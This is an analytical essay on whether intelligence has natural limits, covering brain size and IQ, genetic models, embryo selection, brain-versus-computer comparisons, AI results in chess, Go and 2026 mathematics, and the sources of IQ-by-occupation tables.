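Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), defends a much stricter limit without relying on physics. He argues that natural selection could no longer act on intelligence once language and culture allowed humans to live in very large groups. He concludes that evolution can't make any species smarter than humans, and that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of around 100. Even if selection did stop, that would explain only why brains are not improving now, and would not show that a better brain is impossible. The figure of 100 is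 also uninformative, because aliens who scaled IQ tests as we do would set their own average to 100.

### Brain volume and IQ

Physical arguments about brain size bear on IQ only if people with larger brains score higher, which they do, but not by much. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 in healthy men, and most later studies found weaker ones. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Because researchers disagree about which studies to include and how to correct their results, the paper also reports many alternative analyses, with correlations ranging from 0.10 to 0.37.

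Some researchers prefer a higher figure. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a re-analysis of healthy adults that found 0.31, with values up to 0.39 in studies that used better intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 from a single sample of 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ means that people whose brains are one SD larger than average score 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. If everyone had the same size brain, the SD of IQ would fall only from 15 points to about 14.6. Men and women differ substantially in average brain size but hardly at all in average IQ, so other features of the brain must be able to compensate for volume.

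Part of the link between brain size and intelligence may be causal. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* used genetic variants associated with larger brains as a natural experiment, since people inherit them largely by chance. Larger brains seemed to raise cognitive ability, but the estimated size of the effect varied noticeably between variants. A more specific feature than volume may matter, since *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* cites evidence that the link is mostly genetic and comes from the surface area of the cortex, not its thickness.

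### The genetic argument that people are far from the limit

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, asks how much better a brain could be if it combined gene variants that people already carry, ignoring the physics. A variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. Hsu estimates that roughly 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, and that most of the rarer versions are harmful. He thinks their effects mostly add up, so a harmful version lowers intelligence by about the same amount whatever other variants a person has.

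In a toy model, 10,000 genetic variants each have a harmful version that 10% of people carry, and all the harmful versions do equal damage. The average person has 1,000 harmful versions, with an SD of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Someone with 970 is one SD above average in genetic potential, and someone with 910 is three SDs above. A person with none would be 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33 SDs above average.

The distance depends on the assumptions:

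| Number of variants | Share of people with the harmful version | Average number per person | SD | Best genotype, in SDs above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

The top row gives the 100 SDs that Hsu mentions. With only 100 variants, the best genotype would be rare but would already exist, while with thousands it is far beyond anyone who has ever lived. If there are 10,000 variants and a 10% chance of having the harmful version of each, the chance of being born with none is about one in 10<sup>458</sup>.

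Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants is weak. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 more differences for each SD of difference in ability. But random fluctuations in his data were larger than that, and he treats the result mainly as an upper bound. The weakness of the estimate matters less because the table shows a wide gap even for 1,000 variants.

The assumption that genes' effects add up has better support. If they do, relatives should resemble each other in proportion to the genes they share. The IQs of identical twins raised apart, who share all their genes, correlate at 0.77. The IQs of full siblings raised apart, who share about half, correlate at 0.38, almost exactly half as much. Both figures come from small samples (87 and 144 pairs). *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), a twin analysis, found that genes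 with additive effects accounted for 66% of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Breeders have also moved traits far beyond their original range. In the longest experiment, they have selected maize for oil content for more than 100 generations. The high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, and progress continues. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. Perhaps no wild chicken has ever laid as many eggs as an ordinary farm hen, even though the wild population already carried many of the genetic variants that make farm hens lay so often.

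### Objections to adding up the variants

Hsu's calculation can't reveal a physical limit on intelligence because it doesn't include any physical constraints. He estimates that about as many variants affect height as intelligence. With an SD of 7 cm and a heritability of 77% (the share of the variation that is due to genes), the same model predicts that a person with the best genotype for height would be about two metres taller than average, or nearly four metres tall. Few biologists would expect such a person's heart and bones to work. The arithmetic may be sound for the first few SDs, but height would reach a physical limit long before four metres. The same could be true of intelligence, but we don't know where its limit would be.

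Genetic effects that add up in ordinary people may also stop adding up far outside the normal range. In the toy model with an SD of 30, nearly everyone who has ever lived would have between 800 and 1,200 harmful versions. The best genotype has none, so our observations cover only a fifth of the distance from the average of 1,000 to the best.

A curve can look straight over that fifth and flatten out later. Suppose ability levels off at 15 SDs above average, and removing each harmful version closes the same small fraction of the remaining gap. Someone who would be two SDs above average in the purely additive model would then be 1.87 SDs above, a difference most studies would miss. A person with no harmful versions would be 13 SDs above average, compared with 33 in the additive model. That is still an enormous improvement, but it would be much smaller if ability leveled off at a lower point.

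Hsu's own case for additivity shows how interactions between gene variants could stay hidden. If two harmful variants each occur in 10% of people, only 1% have both, so any interaction between them makes little difference to the population as a whole. Additive models can therefore predict differences between ordinary people well, but interactions might still matter in a genotype that nobody has. Some existing data also show interactions. The 2026 twin analysis found that additive genetic effects explained only 37% of the variation in reading ability, and that cognitive traits in general also reflected dominance (a second copy of a variant has a different effect from the first) and epistasis (the effect of one variant depends on another).

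Many genetic variants affect several traits at once. *The evolution of genetic architectures underlying quantitative traits* (2012) models traits in which variants both modify one another and contribute to other traits. A variant that slightly lowers test scores might improve fertility or resistance to infection, and replacing it would lose that benefit. Maize is a poor guide to these trade-offs in humans. A kernel can hold more oil by holding less starch, and a farmer can look after a plant that would not survive in the wild, but a human brain has to keep a person healthy and sane for decades.

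None of these objections shows that today's best minds are at the limit. To defend the stronger version of premise 1, a forecaster would have to show that the curve flattens just above the present human range, and there is no evidence that it does.

### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the most practical way to use such variants. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted score. To estimate the possible gain, suppose that additive genes account for half of the variation in IQ. Half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings in the same family, so siblings' genetic potential has an SD of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos will be 1.54 SDs above their average, which is 11.5 points.

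That calculation assumes perfect prediction. The last column of this table assumes a predictor that captures 10% of the genetic variation between siblings, which reduces the gain to 32% (√0.1) of the full amount.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with 10% of the variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
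| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

The weaker predictor is more realistic. Researchers build predictors by comparing unrelated people, and the results partly reflect family background. Parents with certain genetic variants may also be richer or read more to their children. Embryos from the same parents share that background, so it can't help tell them apart. An ordinary IVF cycle also yields a handful of embryos, not a hundred, and some of them won't lead to a birth.

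Even the largest gain in the table would not test premise 1. A 24-point gain would give a child of average parents an IQ of about 124, which is common. Going beyond the present human range would take several generations of selection, and each round would rely more heavily on effects continuing to add up.

### From a physical limit to an IQ

The evidence supports a soft limit for brains with the present design, where each further improvement takes more resources and adds less. It does not support the forecast's next step, which is to set that limit at a particular IQ. Hofman gives his limit in cubic centimetres, Laughlin in nanometres, and Zheng and Meister in bits per second, and none of them converts it into IQ points.

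Converting a limit on brain size into a limit on IQ gives an implausible result. If the SD of brain volume is 10% of the average, or 140 cm³, Hofman's peak of 3,500 cm³ is 15 SDs above the present average of 1,400 cm³. At 3.6 IQ points per SD, a person with a brain of this optimal size would have an IQ of 154. But about 1.3 million people alive today should score above that, with brains of ordinary size. Using the lowest and highest correlations that Pietschnig and colleagues found changes the supposed ceiling to 122 or 183.

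The genetic model gives a different answer. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one genetic SD is worth 10.6 points, and the best genotype, 33 genetic SDs above the mean, would have an IQ of about 450. That figure is subject to the doubts about additivity and to the problems of any IQ far outside the range of living people. None of this work produces a biological limit of 160 or 200.

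## How to judge whether machines can go beyond the best humans

Limits on human brains matter to the forecast only if machines can exceed them. Most of those limits come from food, cells, skulls and childbirth, which don't constrain computers, so machines have at least some room to go beyond us. It is harder to judge how much of that room they can use. We can answer part of this by comparing hardware, but the rest requires looking at tasks that both people and machines have seriously attempted.

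### Brains and computers compared

A human brain has more than 86 billion neurons, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). This table compares the brain with the computers that run AI.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | A neuron fires about 100 times a second | A transistor switches billions of times a second |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in fast axons | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
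| Size | About 1.4 litres | As many buildings as the owner can pay for |
| Power | 20 watts | A gigawatt for a very large data centre |
| Memory | Perhaps 50 terabytes | As much storage as the owner buys |
| Copying | Every newborn starts learning from scratch | A one-terabyte file crosses a 10-gigabit link in 13 minutes |
| Working time | About 1,900 hours a year in a full-time job | 8,760 hours a year |

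Faster signals remove most of the delay that comes with size. A signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could pass messages across itself as quickly as a brain does. A brain is so efficient that a gigawatt would run 50 million of them, but a machine can be much less efficient if its owner pays for the electricity.

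*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a human. It starts from the first row of the table, where a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires 100 times, a ratio of 10 million. It then allows 1,000 transistor steps in a row for the work of one neural spike, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. At that speed, a machine would do a year's human thinking in 53 minutes.

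Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what physics permits, which doesn't guarantee that any existing AI is that fast. Their 1,000 steps cover only passing on a spike, and they acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation a neuron needs to decide whether to fire. Present systems also spend much of their time moving data. Suppose a language model has to read 500 gigabytes of weights (the numbers set by training) for every word it writes, and its memory delivers 5 terabytes a second. It can write at most ten words a second, which is five times as fast as a good typist, not 10,000 times.

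But computing power is growing quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three annual trends. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on computing rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. For every copy of today's AI that can run now, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

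The same report leaves open how computing power translates into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a 10-billion-fold increase yields only ten steps. We can therefore infer from hardware that machines have room to exceed the human level, but not how far they will exceed it.

### The distance from the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's well-known picture of that room, in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, is a horizontal line that runs far to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein crowded near the left end. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on this line, though it looks to us like the whole range of intelligence. An AI that moved steadily to the right would pass from one to the other almost at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

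The line measures distance in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks that only minor adjustments separate them. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, gives a genetic reason. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the genes. Complicated machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein can't have had a whole mental organ that other people lack.

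When Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the picture in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias objected instead that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the mouse belongs close to Einstein too in the space of brain designs. If so, a small difference in design can come with an enormous difference in ability.

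Chess shows how wide the range of human performance can be. A beginner might have an Elo rating of 800 and a world champion 2,800. They have the same kind of brain, but the beginner's expected score against the champion is one point in 100,000 games. Computers took decades to cross that range. A program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

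So the picture gives good reason to doubt that Einstein marks the end of the scale, but it isn't a reliable way to predict how fast an AI will pass him. It also can't be combined with a chart of AI progress in IQ points, because the IQ scale puts the village idiot and Einstein near opposite ends.

Yudkowsky and Soares now make a more careful claim. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more hardware doesn't always make an AI smarter, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason why AI should stop improving close to the human range. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people still far outdo chimpanzees. This is a sound reply to anyone who assumes a limit at the human level, but it doesn't show how hard further progress will be.

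### Kelly: there is no single ladder

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks the line should not exist. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) describes intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly adds an engineer's rule that no design can be the best at everything. He expects machines to beat us in many ways, but no single machine to beat us in all of them, just as two centuries of industry have not produced a machine that outdoes an average person at every physical task.

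This is a serious objection to the phrase "smarter than humans", but a weaker one to forecasts about particular tasks. If a machine is better than a person at every skill a task requires, it will do the task better, however we weight the skills. For example, the power loom put hand-weavers out of work even though it could only weave.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies in detail to Kelly's rule about trade-offs. The essay accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that brains have to meet many demands that an AI doesn't, such as surviving infections, running a body and keeping up with the politics of a small group. An artificial system could give up those abilities in exchange for better reasoning. It could also switch between ways of thinking, so a setting that helps memory but harms creativity wouldn't have to be permanent.

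The essay also points out that human abilities tend to rise together, which seems to contradict strict trade-offs. This is less persuasive, because positive correlations between people don't show that an individual brain has no trade-offs. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, but each of them still has to choose how to spend the next pound.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed Kelly's argument on his blog but later took a different view of machines. He writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that "organic brains are limited, digital brains aren't", because nobody has to build an artificial network from a few thousand genes or fit it through a birth canal.

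Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. He is right that nobody had proved otherwise for intelligence as a whole. For a single skill, though, we can check whether anything outperforms the best humans, and in several cases something does.

### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that no mind can become arbitrarily intelligent on its own. He wrote that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Even today, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, because most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman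 brain would depend on the same surroundings and would improve only as fast as they did. MIRI's reply quotes the essay at length.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using technology and other means. The distinction explains how people with much the same brains as their ancestors can now fly to the Moon.

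Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The theorem is true, but nearly all of those problems have no pattern. MIRI illustrates this with an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151 ÷ 227, or 67%. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. It does better in a world where some coins are biased, and a person who can also spot alternating heads and tails does better still. Our world has patterns, so one mind can be more general than another in a useful sense.

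Culture is the stronger part of Chollet's case, and Go is the best test of it. Every human champion learns from teachers and from a huge store of old games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, also began with human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without the culture that every human expert needs. It started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and reached a level far above any human.

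Most AI systems outside board games use human culture, but this doesn't limit them to human ability, because they can read the same books we do, and more of them. A group also isn't always stronger than its best member. Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Chollet's only remaining point is that a machine may have to wait for the rest of the world.

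Kelly gives the clearest reasons for such waiting. Cells grow at their own speed, and physicists can't find out what a particle does without building the collider. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would cut that to just over eight years.

### Deutsch: people can already understand anything

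The physicist David Deutsch argues, most fully in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people can create and understand explanations of anything that has an explanation. He considers people universal in this sense, much as any ordinary computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. In his view, a machine might be faster or remember more, but it could not have a thought that people could never understand, and people can use computers to make up for their own slowness.

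Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't refute the forecast, which is about what people and machines will actually do. Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time and storage, but that nobody can ignore either. In November 2026, a mathematician released a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines. At one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, a person would need eight years to read it. She might understand each step, but she would still have to rely on a machine to check whether the whole proof was sound.

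### Limits that apply to every mind

Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists some limits that would apply to any reasoner, evolved or built. Signals can't travel faster than light, and computation gives off heat. In many planning and scheduling problems, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a computer has just enough time to try every combination of 60 yes-or-no choices, a computer a million times as fast can manage only 80. Similarly, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely extends a reliable forecast by about 20 days.

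The available evidence also limits what a mind can work out. It can't tell some causes apart by observation alone, however much data it has, so it must run an experiment. Much of the past has left no evidence to study.

Such limits would protect the human lead, or at least a tie, only where people are already close to them. In noughts and crosses, a careful child plays perfectly, so even the largest computer can do no better than draw with her. In weather forecasting, machines may become better than us before they reach a limit. Raye himself doesn't think that people are near the limit in general. He expects that a machine could produce huge amounts of new knowledge just by making better use of existing computers and avoiding human weaknesses such as fatigue, a small working memory and wishful thinking.

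### Does learning from people cap a machine at their level?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, so it seems they can write no better than the best people. This argument has some force, because a perfect imitator of human physicists would presumably repeat their mistakes, and no text contains discoveries that nobody has made.

But a program that learns from people can become more accurate than they are. Suppose three students each answer 70% of test questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A program that copies the majority answer will be right 78% of the time. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers in seconds and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor the number.

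Besides training models to imitate people, developers let them attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. AlphaGo Zero learned this way from its own wins and losses. A program that checks mathematical proofs can determine which attempts succeed, as the rules of Go do, because it accepts any correct proof, including one no human has thought of. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on data AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world may overcome a shortage of good human data.

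The cap is more plausible where success is hard to score. If the only way to judge an essay on ethics is to ask people whether they like it, training will push a model towards writing what people like. Its essays might still be better than any of those people could write, but it would be hard to tell.

### Chess: how far ahead is the machine?

Chess has the great advantage that we can count wins. The Elo formula gives a player's expected score, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point, as

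*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where *d* is the player's lead in rating points. Suppose an engine's rating is 700 points above the human champion's. Then 10<sup>−700/400</sup> is 0.018, and *E* is 1 ÷ 1.018, or 0.98. In 100 games, the champion could expect a little under two points, perhaps from three or four draws and no wins.

The 700-point gap is less reliable than it looks, because humans get their ratings mostly by playing other humans, and engines by playing other engines. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. The gap between an engine list and a human list depends on the starting points chosen by the people who run the lists, and on the few games that link the two groups.

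The engine is ahead despite this uncertainty about the size of its lead. With a true gap of 400 points, the engine would still score 91%, and with a gap of 1,000, it would score 99.7%. Machines have clearly passed the best humans at chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was evidence about one domain.

### Go: the best humans were not at their limit

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen. Human play became markedly better after programs surpassed the best players. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and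 those new moves became better.

The players' genes can't have changed in those few years, so the best play before AlphaGo was not at a biological limit. Some of the improvement may come from memorising moves the programs often play, but human brains were still capable of better Go than anyone had played. An estimate of that limit based on the 2015 champion would have been too low.

DeepMind later used one learning method, AlphaZero, to reach a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though it trained a separate network for each game. All three games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy for a program to practise.

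### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a much broader test. Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, can't show that a machine exceeds the best humans, because someone already knows the answers and a perfect score only ties with the best contestants. Open problems are a better test because every mathematician who has tried to solve them has failed.

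AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Erdős unit distance conjecture. By November, companies had claimed far bigger results. Before accepting them, we need to know how much outsiders have checked.

| Date | Result | Who claimed it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Has computer-checked code, which differs from the written proof |
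| 6 October | 372 long-standing problems | OpenAI | 127 have computer-checkable code |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis false | OpenAI | Proofs released for experts to study |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI | Proof withheld |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Independent groups confirmed the code |

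This code is usually written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean works by strict logic, unlike the statistical models that find the proofs.

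A successful check doesn't guarantee that the code proves what its author says it does. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim is harder to assess. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

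The October batch should also be judged by its success rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, so 372 solutions make a success rate of about 9%. The company has not said which problems the agents failed to solve. The rate should be weighed against the difficulty of the problems, which people had failed to solve, and the computing used. The average solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

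#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has the best checks of all these results. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians care about it because those points determine how closely they can estimate the number of primes below a given size. People claim to have proved it every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out.

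Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it without errors within a day. The volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own check and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, though not the most general one.

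Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The checks establish that the proof is correct, but not how much of it was Claude's work. For that we have mainly Alpöge's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one specific contribution, Claude's suggestion of how long to make a chain of steps in the argument. Alpöge also admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. A very good mathematician and an AI seem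 to have done together what no mathematician had managed alone in 167 years.

Even that may need a correction. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, humans could solve the problem without AI, and the AI's advantage was speed.

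Predictions of AI's limits have not been very accurate here. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of 2026.

#### How far the results extend

AI has not overtaken people in every part of mathematics. Mathematicians have long competed to find elliptic curves, a type of equation, with the highest possible rank, which roughly counts the separate families of solutions that are fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI-assisted searches of about 10<sup>19</sup> curves have raised the record from 29, set by humans, to 32. But all the new curves come from a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006. No person or machine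 seems to have the new idea that would show whether rank has an upper limit.

In these results, AI systems solved problems in many branches of mathematics that experts had failed to solve, sometimes with a mathematician's help and, according to OpenAI, often without it. This is a much broader achievement than winning at Go. AI has made similar progress in programming. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks.

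Neither achievement implies that the same systems surpass people in general. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can test proofs and programs thousands of times an hour and report exactly where they fail, so a model can practise on them without waiting for anyone. Planning a wedding is harder to practise because each wedding happens once and the guests may be too polite to say what went wrong.

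## How to read a table of IQ by occupation

Premise 3 of the forecast is that IQ levels correspond to occupations. Relying on it requires a table that gives an IQ for each job, with scientists and lawyers near the top and packers and labourers near the bottom. Such tables come mainly from US Army tests from the Second World War, a study of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, and a British household survey.

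### The Army tables

Armies test large numbers of people from every trade, so they produced the first tables of this kind. Wolfram (2023), in *(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy*, traces the tables to the last months of the First World War, when the psychologist Robert Yerkes tested 18,423 American soldiers and sorted them by civilian job. In the Second World War, recruits took the Army General Classification Test, which measured mainly verbal and numerical ability. In 1945, Harrell and Harrell published results for 18,782 white Air Force recruits in 74 occupations.

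Naomi Stewart, a personnel technician, produced a more detailed table for the Army. For Stewart (1945), *Relationship Between Main Civilian Occupation and Army General Classification Test Standard Score*, she took the white enlisted men whose serial numbers ended in 18 or 74, about 2% of the total, and grouped them by their main civilian occupation. An article she published in 1947 covers 83,618 men in 227 occupations and probably uses the same survey. These are some of the 1945 results:

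| Occupation | Men | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 216 | 114 | 129 | 143 |
| Teacher | 360 | 110 | 124 | 140 |
| Auditor | 89 | 88 | 124 | 145 |
| General clerk | 2,063 | 97 | 117 | 133 |
| Salesman | 859 | 94 | 115 | 133 |
| Toolmaker | 147 | 92 | 112 | 129 |
| Shipping clerk | 408 | 89 | 111 | 128 |

Further down the list, the median was 102 for car mechanics, 96 for cooks, 93 for labourers, 86 for farmers and 85 for lumberjacks.

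The sample contains no women, no black soldiers and no officers. Many professionals became officers, so the table includes only the lawyers and engineers who did not. The sample also leaves out men the Army rejected and men it let stay in essential civilian jobs. Stewart warned that these gaps distorted the figures, especially for professional jobs.

Some of the men also had the wrong occupation on their records. Continuity writers, who write linking material for radio programmes, were among the lowest-scoring groups, alongside unskilled labourers. Their job code was 490 and the code for labourers was 590, so Stewart concluded that the 31 "writers" were probably labourers. She also attributed the geographers' median of only 91 partly to coding errors.

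Army scores look like IQs but are on a different scale. Among white enlisted men in 1944, the 90th percentile was 127 and the 10th was 73. On the IQ scale, those percentiles are 119 and 81. Copying Army scores into an IQ table therefore exaggerates the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs.

### The Wisconsin study

*Meritocracy, Cognitive Ability, and the Sources of Occupational Success* (Hauser, 2002) used the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed 10,317 men and women who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. They took a group test of mental ability, the Henmon–Nelson, in high school. Researchers later asked about their first jobs and the jobs they held in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

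The early test date is an advantage because a job can't have affected a score that someone got at school. The Army, by contrast, tested men who had already worked for years. But the study covers a single state and leaves out everyone who dropped out of high school, which removes many of the lowest scorers. The sample is also too small for a detailed table, so Hauser could give averages for only 65 broad groups of occupations.

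### The British table

Wolfram's table is the best available for most purposes, because it is recent and comes from a sample designed to represent a whole country. He used Understanding Society, a survey of more than 40,000 UK households that began in 2009. Between January 2011 and April 2013, interviewers gave respondents aged 16 and over five short tests:

- recalling a list of words
- completing number series
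- solving everyday arithmetic problems
- subtracting repeatedly from a number
- naming as many animals as possible in a minute

Veterinarians did so much better than everyone else at naming animals that Wolfram removed them from the sample. He adjusted the results for age, extracted a general factor, and converted people's ranks to IQs. He had both a score and an occupation for 29,036 people.

The tests are much less reliable than a full IQ test. Wolfram puts their reliability at about 0.71, compared with 0.97 for the full-scale score on the Wechsler test for children. This kind of error mostly averages out across a large occupation, but it makes individual scores less trustworthy.

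#### Small-area estimation

Even a survey of this size includes few people from rare jobs. A tenth of the occupations had fewer than about nine respondents. If IQs within an occupation have a standard deviation of 13, the average of nine people has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points either way, which is too wide for ranking jobs.

Wolfram dealt with this by using small-area estimation, a method that statisticians developed for places where a survey reached only a few people. It combines the average of the people tested with a prediction from other information about the occupation. For the prediction, he used O*NET, a US database in which experts rate the abilities, skills, interests and knowledge that each job calls for. The formula is

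estimate = *γ* × (average of those tested) + (1 − *γ*) × (predicted average),

where *γ* is a weight between 0 and 1, given by *γ* = *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *ψ*). Here *ψ* is the variance of the sampling error in the tested average, and *σ*² is the variance of the true averages around the predictions. The fewer people the survey reached, the larger *ψ* is, and the more the estimate depends on the prediction.

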